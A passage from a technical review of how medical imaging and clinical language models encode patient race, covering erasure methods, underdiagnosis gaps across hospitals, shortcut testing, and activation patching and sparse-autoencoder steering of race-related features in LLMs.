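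Real representations keep a lot of information that nonlinear classifiers can still recover after removal. When Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove gender from word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. In Kim and colleagues' residualised embeddings, a multilayer probe recovered race with an AUROC of 0.91 and sex with 0.97.

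The 0.91 is higher than the 0.83 that a linear probe averaged before any removal, but some of it may be a side effect of residualisation. Suppose a number in the representation is always 0 or 1, and is 1 for 30% of White patients and 40% of Black patients. Subtracting each group's average gives −0.3 or 0.7 for White patients and −0.4 or 0.6 for Black patients. The averages are now equal, but because the subtraction shifted each group by a different amount, anyone who knows the four possible values can read race perfectly from a number that was almost no use for this before.

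In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found this kind of effect in real X-rays. They used Weber and colleagues' method to remove information about whether a patient had a chest tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a multilayer probe's AUROC for identifying tubes was then 0.066 to 0.142 higher than with the original embeddings. LEACE can't add information this way, because it computes the new representation from the old one without using the label. This may partly explain why the multilayer probes in Askari and Golnari's study recovered so much less race information (0.59 and 0.67).

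Race information that remains after linear erasure matters if the head is nonlinear or if users will fine-tune the model. Kim and colleagues checked this by applying a nonlinear transformation to the embeddings and then erasing five attributes with INLP, using random directions as a control. Erasing heart failure and age still had the largest effects. Erasing race and sex had the smallest, roughly a fifth of the effect for heart failure. So the order of the attributes doesn't seem to depend on the removal being linear. The effect of race was small but not zero, and some nonlinear race information may have survived even this erasure.

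### When erasing an attribute removes signs of illness

He and colleagues' main experiment shows that erasing an attribute can also remove much of the clinical information available to a linear classifier. They used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand to predict pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. When they erased tube status from RAD-DINO's embeddings with LEACE, a linear classifier's AUROC for pneumothorax fell from 0.907 to 0.731. A multilayer classifier's AUROC fell by only 0.021, so most of the information was still there in a form that a linear classifier can't use.

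Part of the linear loss is welcome, because a model that detects tubes isn't detecting untreated disease. But the AUROC also fell from 0.886 to 0.808 among X-rays without a tube, so the erasure removed real signs of pneumothorax too.

Race is much less closely tied to any diagnosis, so removing it should reduce AUROC far less, but the error rates can still shift noticeably. LEACE forces a linear head to give Black and White patients the same average score, even if one group has more disease. Suppose 27% of White patients and 16% of Black patients have an effusion, and an effusion raises the score by the same amount s in both groups. The averages can be equal only if Black patients without an effusion score 0.11s higher than White patients without one.

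If the AUROC within each group is 0.90 and the scores follow normal curves, s is 1.81 standard deviations and the forced difference is 0.20. A cut-off that gives false alarms for 20% of White patients without an effusion would then give them for 26% of Black patients without one. At that cut-off, the head would miss 17% of effusions in White patients and 12% in Black patients. The erasure would therefore cause a head that had treated equally ill patients equally to treat them differently by race.

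The same arithmetic may explain much of what Askari and Golnari found for age. Older patients have fewer normal X-rays, so equalising the averages should make a model call them "no finding" more often and young patients less often. This matches the results on BiomedCLIP, where the gap shrank for patients under 40, while patients over 80 went from 0.027 below the reference group to 0.035 above it. The smaller gap for young patients still changes who gets missed, but it isn't evidence that the original model used age as a shortcut.

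One remedy is to erase the attribute separately among patients with and without the disease, which can preserve the real difference in how common the disease is. Ravfogel and colleagues used a version of this in INLP by training each probe on people from a single profession. When He and colleagues built it into LEACE, the linear AUROC for pneumothorax recovered to 0.865, while tube status was about as hard to detect within each diagnosis as after ordinary LEACE. Applied to race, this would test whether predictions depend on it among patients with the same diagnosis, which is closer to what most people mean by reliance. It requires enough patients of each race with and without the disease, and it can't correct for diagnoses that doctors recorded less accurately in one group.

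## Comparing models: race encoding and gaps in error rates

Erasure tests one representation at a time. Researchers can also train many models that encode race to different degrees, then check whether the models that encode it more strongly have larger gaps in error rates between groups. If the models use race as a shortcut, stronger encoding should generally go with larger gaps. But the two can also rise together for other reasons, so researchers need to know what else differs between the models.

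### Missed disease and false alarms

Suppose a model looks for pleural effusion in 1,000 White and 1,000 Black patients, with these results:

| Group | Ill, flagged | Ill, missed | Well, flagged | Well, cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 240 | 60 | 160 | 540 |
| Black | 120 | 80 | 80 | 720 |

The false-negative rate is the share of ill patients the model misses. Here it is 60/300 = 20% for White patients and 80/200 = 40% for Black patients, a gap of 20 percentage points. The false-positive rate is the share of well patients the model flags. It is 160/700 = 23% for White patients and 80/800 = 10% for Black patients, a gap of 13 points in the other direction.

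Underdiagnosis means calling an ill patient healthy. Studies of it compare groups' false-negative rates for diseases such as effusion and their false-positive rates for "no finding", where a false positive means that the model wrongly predicted a normal X-ray. A model satisfies equalised odds for a label if its false-negative and false-positive rates for that label are each the same in every group.

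Both rates depend on the cut-off, which studies set differently. Askari and Golnari chose the cut-off that maximises Youden's J, while other researchers maximise the F1 score, another way of balancing missed cases against false alarms. The sizes of the gaps are therefore hard to compare across studies.

### 3,456 chest X-ray models

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the largest comparison of this kind in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained networks on MIMIC X-rays, each to detect one of four labels ("no finding", effusion, pneumothorax or an enlarged heart). They trained one model for every combination of label, attribute (age, sex, race, or sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds, for a total of 3,456 models.

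For each model, they froze the backbone and trained a logistic regression to predict the attribute. They then measured the underdiagnosis gap between two groups, such as Black and White patients, or patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Models with ordinary training had gaps for all four attributes, as large as 30 points for age. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly also tended to have larger gaps:

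| Label | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

A correlation of 0.71 means that encoding accounts, statistically, for about half of the variation in the gap (0.71² = 0.50).

The evidence is weaker than the total of 3,456 models might suggest, because the p-values that Yang and colleagues report imply that each correlation comes from only about 24 to 34 models. Each pair of label and attribute had 36 models with ordinary training, and Yang and colleagues excluded any with an AUROC below 0.7, so the correlations probably cover only the ordinarily trained models that remained. If so, the models differed only in their random seed and two settings, the size of the training steps and the penalty on large weights. Both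 settings affect much more than how strongly a model encodes race.

Yang and colleagues conclude that medical imaging models use demographic shortcuts, though they acknowledge that a model may encode an attribute without using it. The correlations between encoding and gaps in error rates can't alone establish that conclusion, because the quality of the model could affect both.

For example, suppose severity is 0 for healthy patients, 1 for ill young patients and 2 for ill old patients. A model outputs k times the severity plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so a better model has a higher k. It classifies patients as healthy if the output is below 0.84, which correctly classifies 80% of healthy patients.

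| Model | AUROC for age among ill patients | Ill young patients called healthy | Ill old patients called healthy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 0.64 | 63.3% | 43.6% | 19.7 points |
| k = 1 | 0.76 | 43.6% | 12.3% | 31.3 points |

The better model encodes age more strongly and has a larger gap in error rates between the two age groups, although both models respond only to severity. It also misses fewer patients in both groups.

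The correlation doesn't appear in every set of models either. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, kept RAD-DINO frozen and trained disease classifiers on features from different layers. AUROCs for predicting race were 0.86 to 0.88 with the early layers and about 0.95 with the late layers, yet the classifiers trained on early layers had the largest performance gaps between groups. Choosing the features that encode race least can therefore leave larger gaps. This doesn't directly contradict Yang and colleagues, because the study tested only four combinations of layers and measured gaps in AUROC rather than error rates.

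### Removing the attribute during training

Two of the six training methods try to remove the attribute from the representation. The first, DANN (domain-adversarial neural network), adds a second head that learns to predict race. The backbone gets the opposite of the training signal that would help this head:

θ ← θ − η(∂L_disease/∂θ − λ ∂L_race/∂θ)

Here θ stands for the backbone's weights, η is the step size, each L is the error of one of the two heads, and λ sets how strongly race information is removed. The backbone learns to detect disease while making race harder to predict. The second method, CDANN, also takes the disease label into account, as the within-diagnosis version of LEACE does.

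Two other methods change how much each patient counts in training. ReSample rebalances the groups, and GroupDRO makes the group with the largest error count more. The remaining two are ordinary training and a general technique that averages the network's weights over time.

With ordinary training, the models missed an enlarged heart about 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in the other. Some models trained with DANN or GroupDRO closed this gap at a similar AUROC. GroupDRO doesn't directly remove information from the representation, so a method can close a gap without targeting the encoding.

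For "no finding", the models with smaller gaps in error rates had lower F1 scores. They also had larger differences in calibration between groups, with correlations of −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 30% risk, about 30% are ill.

### Fairness at other hospitals

Yang and colleagues then tested the MIMIC models on five other collections, from California, Maryland (two), Spain and Vietnam. Models with a high AUROC on MIMIC usually had a high AUROC elsewhere, but gaps in error rates were much less consistent. The correlation between a model's gap on MIMIC and its gap elsewhere was 0.98 for effusion and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race. It was negative for five of the 16 pairs of label and attribute, and weak for another three.

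A gap in error rates can change because moving a model to a new hospital affects one group more than another. In one test, a CheXpert model for "no finding" had almost the same false-positive rate for men and women at Stanford. On the MIMIC X-rays, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points.

A developer usually has no data from the hospitals that will use the model. Yang and colleagues therefore compared eight rules for picking a model using only MIMIC results, and measured how much less fair each pick was than the fairest available model at the new site. Picking the model that encoded the attribute least led to smaller gaps there than picking the model with the smallest gap in MIMIC. Among the training methods, DANN had the smallest average gaps at new sites.

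This result is better evidence of harmful shortcuts than the correlations within MIMIC, because a model that relies on a pattern specific to Boston should do worse where the pattern changes. But models that encode less demographic information may also encode less about Boston's equipment and practices, which would help them elsewhere even if no model used demographic shortcuts.

The result also provides less evidence about race than about age and sex. Only CheXpert, of the five outside collections, has race labels, so by my count of the available labels only 8 of the 42 test settings involve race.

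The published p-values also overstate the certainty. The p-value for comparing the two rules is about 10⁻⁹³, which is too small to come from 42 settings. The test must have treated 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the same settings as separate evidence, and drawing more resamples would have made the p-value even smaller.

### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) took a more direct approach in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They deliberately varied how strongly their models encoded age and measured whether fairness changed with it. Each model had a disease head and an age head on the same backbone, and they multiplied the age head's training signal by a factor before it reached the backbone. A positive factor makes the backbone encode age more strongly, zero gives an ordinary disease model, and a negative factor removes age information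 in the same way as DANN. They used 25 factors and five random seeds, which gave 125 models for each test.

To measure encoding, they froze each backbone and trained a new linear layer to predict age. The average error was 11.9 years for the ordinary effusion model, compared with 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age and 13.6 years for always guessing the average age.

Age is continuous, so they measured unfairness by how steeply the model's decisions change with age, separately for patients with and without the disease. They then averaged the absolute values of the two slopes. A value of 0.01 means the odds of a positive prediction change by about 10.5% per decade of age (e^0.1 = 1.105).

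They tested effusion, atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung) and "abnormal" on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). For effusion, they also made two altered training sets by dropping some patients, one with a larger age difference between patients with and without an effusion, and one with almost none:

| Training set | Age difference | Disease AUROC | Correlation between age error and unfairness |
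|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | close to 0 | 0.883 | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 |

A larger age error indicates weaker encoding, so a negative correlation means that models became fairer as they lost age information. The correlation was strong in the biased set, where a shortcut would help most, and absent in the balanced set.

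How well a model encoded age was a poor guide to its fairness across training sets. Among models that could predict age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, those trained on the balanced set had an average unfairness of 0.0016, or 1.6% per decade, while those trained on the biased set averaged 0.0384, or 47% per decade.

Brown and colleagues set the encoding themselves, so differences in training settings can't explain the correlation as they might in the MIMIC comparison. But removing age information can also damage features that the model needs to detect disease, and on the original data the fairer models had lower AUROCs. Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that changes fairness without considerably improving performance, so whether an effect counts as a shortcut depends partly on how much performance the user is willing to lose.

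They also tested race, using Black and White patients in CheXpert and the label for an enlarged heart. Models that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair (correlation 0.47), and some models were fairer than the ordinary model with no loss in AUROC. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that race encoding can worsen error gaps in a chest X-ray model. However, it covers only one diagnosis at one institution, and the test detects whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure how much of the gap it causes.

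The same test gave a different result for a skin-disease model. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than other patients, the model encoded age strongly, and it detected acne much less often in older patients. Yet changing the encoding had no significant effect on fairness (correlation −0.18, p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut probably isn't the main cause of the gap in detection. The difference between the two results is less clear than this suggests, because the correlation of −0.22 that they count as a shortcut for effusion is almost the same size.

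### CheXzero and the radiologists

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), by Yang and a different team, compared a model's gaps in error rates with those of doctors. The model, CheXzero, is one of the CLIP-based models that Sourget and colleagues probed. It learned from MIMIC without disease labels, and it diagnoses by comparing an X-ray with sentences such as "the patient has pneumonia" and "the patient has no pneumonia".

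On 666 CheXpert X-rays, CheXzero matched or exceeded three radiologists at detecting several conditions, with an AUROC of 0.94 for pleural effusion. But its underdiagnosis gaps by sex, age and race were larger than the radiologists', especially between White men and Black women. On MIMIC, it wrongly classified women, young patients and Black patients as healthy more often than other patients.

The comparison by race involves very few Black patients. About 5% of CheXpert X-rays are from Black patients, so if the test set is similar, it has around 36 Black patients, and only those with a given condition count towards the false-negative rate for that condition. The very small p-values again seem to come from treating bootstrap resamples as data.

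In the CheXzero study, a probe identified women with an AUROC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78, while radiologists did barely better than guessing on race. The study suggests that this encoding might drive the underdiagnosis, but it didn't test whether changing the encoding would change the gaps. The model encoded more demographic information than radiologists could see and had larger gaps than they did, but this is only one data point on whether the two are linked.

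The error rates suggest another explanation: the groups' scores lie in different places relative to the shared cut-off, which can happen even if the model doesn't rely on race. For "no finding", groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis, whereas a model that worked worse for a group would tend to make more errors of both kinds.

### How disease rates and label errors create gaps

The table of counts at the start of this section could come from a model that gives every patient the correct risk. Suppose the X-rays show two kinds of patient, those with a 60% risk of effusion and those with a 10% risk, and the model flags anyone above 50%. If 400 of the 1,000 White patients and 200 of the 1,000 Black patients are in the high-risk group, the counts match the table.

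The model treats patients with the same X-ray findings identically, whatever their race. It still misses 40% of ill Black patients and 20% of ill White patients, because a larger share of the ill Black patients are in the low-risk group. The balanced MIMIC test in Glocker and colleagues' study had the same pattern for effusion, with more misses and fewer false alarms among Black patients. The pattern may have a different cause there, but the gap alone can't establish that the model in that study relied on race.

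Balancing the test set by diagnosis doesn't remove this problem, since it leaves differences in severity. Yang and colleagues also balanced a test set by age, race and disease, and some gaps shrank while others remained.

Label errors can create a gap in measured error rates even when the model works equally well for both groups. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients in each group are ill, and the model detects 90% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of well ones. In the first group, all the labels are right, so the measured false-negative rate is 10%. In the second, the records wrongly list 40 well patients as ill. The model correctly clears 36 of them, but these are counted as misses, along with the 20 ill patients it did miss. The measured false-negative rate is then (20 + 36)/240 = 23%, 13 points higher than in the first group.

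Label errors can also hide a real gap. If radiologists overlook faint effusions in one group and the model does too, the study counts those X-rays as correct negatives. This is a particular concern for MIMIC because software extracts its disease labels from radiologists' reports. Detecting these errors requires an independent check of the diagnosis, such as a CT scan or a second reading by doctors who don't know the first result.

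### Does a fair model need a representation without race?

In *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) argue that removing all demographic information is the wrong goal. If the representation has the same distribution in every group, so do the predictions. The model must then flag the same share of patients in each group, even if the disease is more common in one group.

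A model that flags the same share of two groups must make errors if their true disease rates differ. If it flags a share q of each group and the disease rates are π₀ and π₁, the groups' error rates are at least |q − π₀| and |q − π₁|, so they sum to at least |π₀ − π₁|. In the MIMIC X-rays, the effusion rates are 27% and 16%, so the two error rates must sum to at least 11 percentage points. A perfect model would flag 27% of one group and 16% of the other, so it would not meet the requirement of equal flag rates.

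A weaker requirement is that the representation has the same distribution among ill patients of every group, and likewise among well patients. This allows disease rates to differ and guarantees equal error rates. But it conflicts with calibration, because the same score then corresponds to different risks in groups with different disease rates. Suppose a score is three times as common among ill patients as among well ones, in both groups. In a group with a disease rate of 27%, a patient with this score has a 53% chance of being ill. In a group with a rate of 16%, the chance is 36%.

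The weaker requirement also does not account for severity. If ill patients in one group tend to have milder disease, the backbone can make the groups match only by representing a mild case in one group like a more severe case in the other, so similar patients would be represented differently because of their group. Petersen and colleagues point out that a hospital can equalise error rates without matching the groups' representations, for instance by adjusting the cut-offs, though using a different cut-off for each group requires knowing each patient's race.

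These arguments apply to removing all of the information, but most methods remove only part of it. Petersen and colleagues accept that a mild penalty may help when a model encodes an attribute more strongly than it needs to. They recommend shortcut testing to find harmful reliance on the attribute.

Several of the same researchers put the theory to the test in Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* They used five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, and in the main experiment they removed half of the positive cases from one group to widen the difference in rates. These are the results for census data and for edema (fluid in the lungs), where the attribute was sex:

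| Data and training | AUROC for the task | Probe AUROC for the attribute | Gap in error rates | Gap in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Dutch census, removed overall | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Dutch census, removed within each outcome | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Edema, ordinary | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Edema, removed overall | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
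| Edema, removed within each outcome | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The census results match the theory well. Overall removal made the predictions much worse and increased the gap in error rates sixfold. On the X-rays, it halved the gap and hardly changed the AUROC, but calibration got worse. The probe still predicted sex at 0.62, so the removal was incomplete. Parikh and colleagues suspect that incomplete removal explains many of the benefits in earlier studies. They conclude that developers should reduce excess encoding without trying to eliminate it. In both examples, removal within each outcome worked better than overall removal.

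Other work helps to reconcile this with the results at new hospitals. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove limits on what removing race information can achieve when the test patients come from the same population as the training patients. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) summarizes the result as showing that removal can't be both effective and harmless in that setting. At a new hospital, the link between race and disease may be different, so discarding information that was useful in Boston can improve predictions.

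### When using group information is justified

Sometimes a model should use group information. Breast cancer is much more common in women, and Brown and colleagues add that melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin and keloid scars in people with darker skin. A model that ignored these differences could miss disease. In the CheXzero study, adding the patient's group to the text prompt reduced the gaps for "no finding" and lung opacity, but not for pneumonia. Giving a model a patient's race or sex therefore doesn't always make it less fair.

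The case for using race is weaker than for using sex or age. Skin colour affects how a rash looks, but a racial category is only a rough guide to skin colour. Brown and colleagues say that when an attribute is a social construct or has no known link to the disease, any use of it is likely to be a shortcut. Yang and colleagues note that race may affect disease indirectly, for example through income, and that such effects can vary by place and over time. A model that learns these effects from one hospital's records may misestimate risk for patients elsewhere.

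Petersen and colleagues reply that a model with an implicit representation could learn the relevant physical differences directly, on a continuous scale, without sorting patients into racial categories. This might work better for people of mixed race, whom the usual categories describe poorly. They call this view highly idealised, and a probe couldn't show whether a model had learned the differences this way.

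## Testing reliance inside clinical language models

Comparing error rates between groups means comparing different patients, who may also differ in how sick they are or how accurately doctors recorded their illness. With a language model, researchers can instead change only the race stated in a patient's note and compare the model's answers to the two versions. They can't do this with an X-ray, because the race information is spread through the image and nobody knows which pixels to edit. If the language model's weights are public, researchers can also change the race information inside the model while it processes a note.

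### One case, two patients

Young and Matthews wrote a case of kidney-stone pain for *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). The patient has had pain in the left side for three hours, has vomited twice and can't sit still. The pulse is 104 and there is blood in the urine. One version starts with "a 38-year-old Black man" and another with "a 38-year-old White man". The model returns a pain score from 0 to 10 and one of four options for pain relief, from none to a strong opioid.

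Suppose a model gives the Black patient a score of 7 and a weak opioid, and the White patient an 8 and a strong one. The prompts differ only in the race word, but language models pick their words partly at random, so even identical prompts can produce different answers. With gemma3 12B, a small Google model, two runs of an identical prompt gave different decisions about strong opioids 17.9% of the time. Changing the patient's identity as well raised this only to 19.3%. A single pair is therefore almost no evidence that race changed the answer, and researchers need many cases and repeated runs.

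Young and Matthews collected 58,080 responses from 17 models in 24 configurations. They used six cases of their own and 50 from Q-Pain, a set of pain cases written by a clinician. None of their 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after correction across the whole study. Six were significant after a weaker correction within each configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. On the Q-Pain cases, pain scores differed by at most 0.17 points.

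The opioid results are less conclusive. The margin would have to be about 16 percentage points to cover every difference in how often the models offered an opioid in Q-Pain. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on Q-Pain also offered one to the White man at least 95% of the time, so they could hardly have offered one more often to any other patient.

Irrelevant changes in wording can also change a model's answer, so random sampling isn't the only source of noise. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. They argue that a swap should count as evidence of bias only if it has a larger effect than a paraphrase that changes a similar number of words.

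This is a sensible check, but a paraphrase and a race swap can change decisions at the same rate in different directions. Suppose a paraphrase changes 150 of 1,000 treatment decisions, 75 in each direction, so the same number of patients get treatment as before. A race swap might also change 150, but with 120 patients losing treatment and 30 gaining it, which would lower the treatment rate by 9 percentage points.

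Yang and colleagues therefore also used a regression that measures direction. On Q-Pain, they found no significant disadvantage for Black patients in GPT-2 Large or two Qwen3 models. But they tested only for a disadvantage, and all six estimates pointed towards more treatment for Black patients. One of the GPT-2 estimates had a p-value of 0.999, so a test in the opposite direction would have given about 0.001.

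### When the note implies race

Swapping the race label in a note tests only the effect of that label. Adam and colleagues could still predict race from nursing notes after deleting the words that name it, so the notes contain other clues to race. Those clues remain when a researcher changes "Black" to "White", and a model whose answer doesn't change may still depend on them.

Models may also respond more cautiously when a text states race. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes research by Hofmann and colleagues in which models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes about African Americans when the text stated race, but made negative judgments when only dialect implied it. The gap was especially large for newer models trained with human feedback.

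Young and Matthews also tried names as an indirect cue, such as "Jamal Washington, age 38", and again found no difference that survived correction. But results can depend on which name is chosen. Greg Baker and Todd Walsh both stood for White men, yet gemma3 rated pain across the other groups 0.133 points higher than for Greg Baker and only 0.010 points higher than for Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only reference, a quirk of one name would have looked like a difference between groups. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, chat history and explicit labels, and finds that conclusions vary with the cue used.

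*Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) examined how three models represent race when a sentence states it ("42 yo AA female") and when a sentence implies it through language or country of origin. The sentences came from MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston records. Probes trained on stated race pointed to words such as "African" and "black", while those trained on implied race pointed to places such as Haiti and the Caribbean. The neurons behind stated and implied race overlapped only partly.

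They then asked the models to guess race from the implied cues. Llama-3.1-8B labeled 395 of 537 White patients Asian. Reversing the neurons linked to stated race eliminated each model's most common wrong answer, while reversing those linked to implied race left some of the errors. However, the answer in this task is a race label, so the intervention may only have stopped the model from producing the word "Asian". The result doesn't show that the same neurons affect a diagnosis.

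### Activation patching

Activation patching copies part of a model's internal state from one prompt into another. A language model computes a vector for each token at every layer. Each layer has one component that moves information between tokens and another, the MLP, that processes each token separately.

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, used patching on OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model. When they asked it to describe a typical patient with multiple sclerosis, 94% of the patients were women, compared with about 76% of real patients in the US. To find where the model represents gender, they did the following:

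1. Run the prompt "The patient is Male" and save the MLP's output for "Male" at one layer, say layer 18.
2. Run the request for a patient with multiple sclerosis. At layer 18, replace the MLP's output for the last token of "sclerosis" with the saved vector, sometimes multiplied by a factor c.
3. Let the later layers run as usual and see whether the patient is now a man.
4. Repeat for other layers and tokens.

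They scored each location by how much of the possible increase in the probability of "Male" the patch achieved:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

If the probability rises from 0.06 to 0.53, the score is 0.47/0.94 = 0.5.

For gender, the score peaked at layer 18, on the last token of the disease name. Patching there with c = 1 didn't change the patients' gender, but with c of 2 or more every generated patient was a man. A vector saved from a prompt that mentioned "prostate cancer" without stating gender also worked, and it changed "she" to "he" in sentences about nurses and secretaries. A vector from "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, raised the share of women among colon cancer patients from 8% to 96% without scaling.

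Race was harder to locate and change. OLMo made 74% of its hepatitis B patients Asian, 10% White, 2% Black and 1% Hispanic. Patching affected race both at layer 4 and around layers 18 to 20, and the results varied widely with the target. These are the shares of hepatitis B patients with the target race after patching, without scaling:

| Target race | Layer 4 | Layer 19 | Layers 18–20 together |
|---|---|---|---|
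| Black | 72% | 18% | 45% |
| White | 13% | 17% | 16% |
| Hispanic | 98% | 1% | 98% |

Scaling and wider patches raised the success rate for the White target, but never above 61%. Ahsan and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of race is more spread out than its representation of gender. Most of the table fits that conclusion, although patching a single layer was enough to make the model describe nearly every patient as Hispanic.

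They then tested whether patching affects a clinical judgment. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. This time they patched the model's full state at the last token of the prompt, using vectors from "The patient is Black" and "The patient is White" with c = 2. The model predicted depression risk 8.25 percentage points more often with the Black patch. On gender-neutral versions of the summaries, it predicted risk 3.5 points more often with the female patch than with the male patch.

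| Difference in predicted depression risk | Patched | Stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Female minus male | 3.5 points | 3.6 points |
| Black minus White | 8.25 points | 4.3 points |

The race row is not firm evidence of hidden bias that a stated label fails to reveal. The patched figure is an average over four prompts with a spread of ±5.8 points, which easily includes 4.3, and doubling the vector may have exaggerated the effect.

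The last test required a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Gender moved the correct diagnosis by an average of 0.24 places and race by 0.08. Both differences were statistically significant, but each comes from a single case, so they are weak evidence about other patients.

### Sparse autoencoders

Patching needs a source prompt that contains the concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead searches for concepts in the model's state without being told what to look for. It converts the state h at one token into a much longer list z and then rebuilds the state:

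z = f(Wₑh + bₑ), ĥ = Wz + b

The function f sets small and negative values to zero. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping most of z at zero. The numbers in z are called latents, and ideally each responds to one recognisable concept. For example, one latent in Google's gemma-2-2B responds to heart valve replacements in hospital notes. A public catalogue labels it "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", because in ordinary text it responds to replacing car parts.

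Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, used SAEs with about 16,000 latents to look for race information in gemma-2-2B and gemma-2-9B. They gave each model one discharge summary per patient, drawn from Black and White adults in MIMIC-III, and recorded each latent's highest value in each summary. They trained a logistic regression to predict race from these values, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.

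In both models, the latent most predictive of Black patients responds to mentions of African American ethnicity. By itself, this "Black latent" predicts race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, but those mentions could explain much of the score. If a tenth of the patients were Black and every mention concerned a Black patient, 43% of Black patients' summaries would mention race, and that alone would give an AUROC of about 0.72.

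The latent activates most strongly on "Black" and "African-American", and on conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as preterm labour and high blood pressure in pregnancy. But it also activates on mentions of cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar latent in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. These examples show that the models link such topics with Black patients, but they were selected for the strongest activations, so they can't show how often the link matters.

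### Steering towards "Black"

Steering means changing a latent while the model runs and seeing how the output changes. Ahsan and Wallace increased the Black latent by a fraction α of the largest latent value in the same state, then rebuilt the state:

z′ᵣ = zᵣ + α·z_max, h′ = Wz′ + b

Here r is the position of the Black latent. If the latent starts at 0 and the largest value is 200, an α of 0.03 sets the latent to 6. α was 0.03 for the smaller model and 0.06 for the larger one.

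They gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Steering increased the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Steering with a latent for White patients changed it by −1 and +9 points, respectively. The models also had to state the patient's race and explain their answer, but none of the explanations mentioned race. In one, the model gave stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication as the reasons, so a doctor reading it would have no reason to suspect that race was involved.

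These numbers probably overstate the effect of race. Ahsan and Wallace chose α on 100 other summaries by dividing the share of "yes" answers by a measure of how garbled the text was, which favours settings that produce more "yes" answers. The latent also responds to gunshot wounds and police altercations, so increasing it may suggest violence directly as well as race. The results for White patients aren't directly comparable, because Ahsan and Wallace couldn't find a suitable White latent in the same layer and used later layers instead.

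### Removing the race latents

If the Black latent contributes to a model's output, setting it to zero should change that output. Ahsan and Wallace first tried this when generating fictional patients, 500 for each condition. For comparison, they also tried adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes. The table gives the share of patients who were Black:

| Condition | Model | Before | With instruction | Latent removed |
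|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the latent worked better than the instruction for all three conditions. The removal result is better evidence of reliance than the steering result, because the latent is at or near zero on most text anyway.

The effect almost disappeared on more realistic tasks. Ahsan and Wallace inserted "African-American" or "white" into real hospital summaries and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of the three conditions. They also used Q-Pain, asking whether to offer pain medication. They measured the model's preference for "yes" over "no" in log-odds:

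| Task | Model | Black minus White |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 0.18 |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 |
| Pain medication | 2B | 0.17 |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 |

All five differences were statistically significant. A shift of 0.15 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 54%, and a shift of 0.51 would raise it to 62%. For pain medication, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured White patients.

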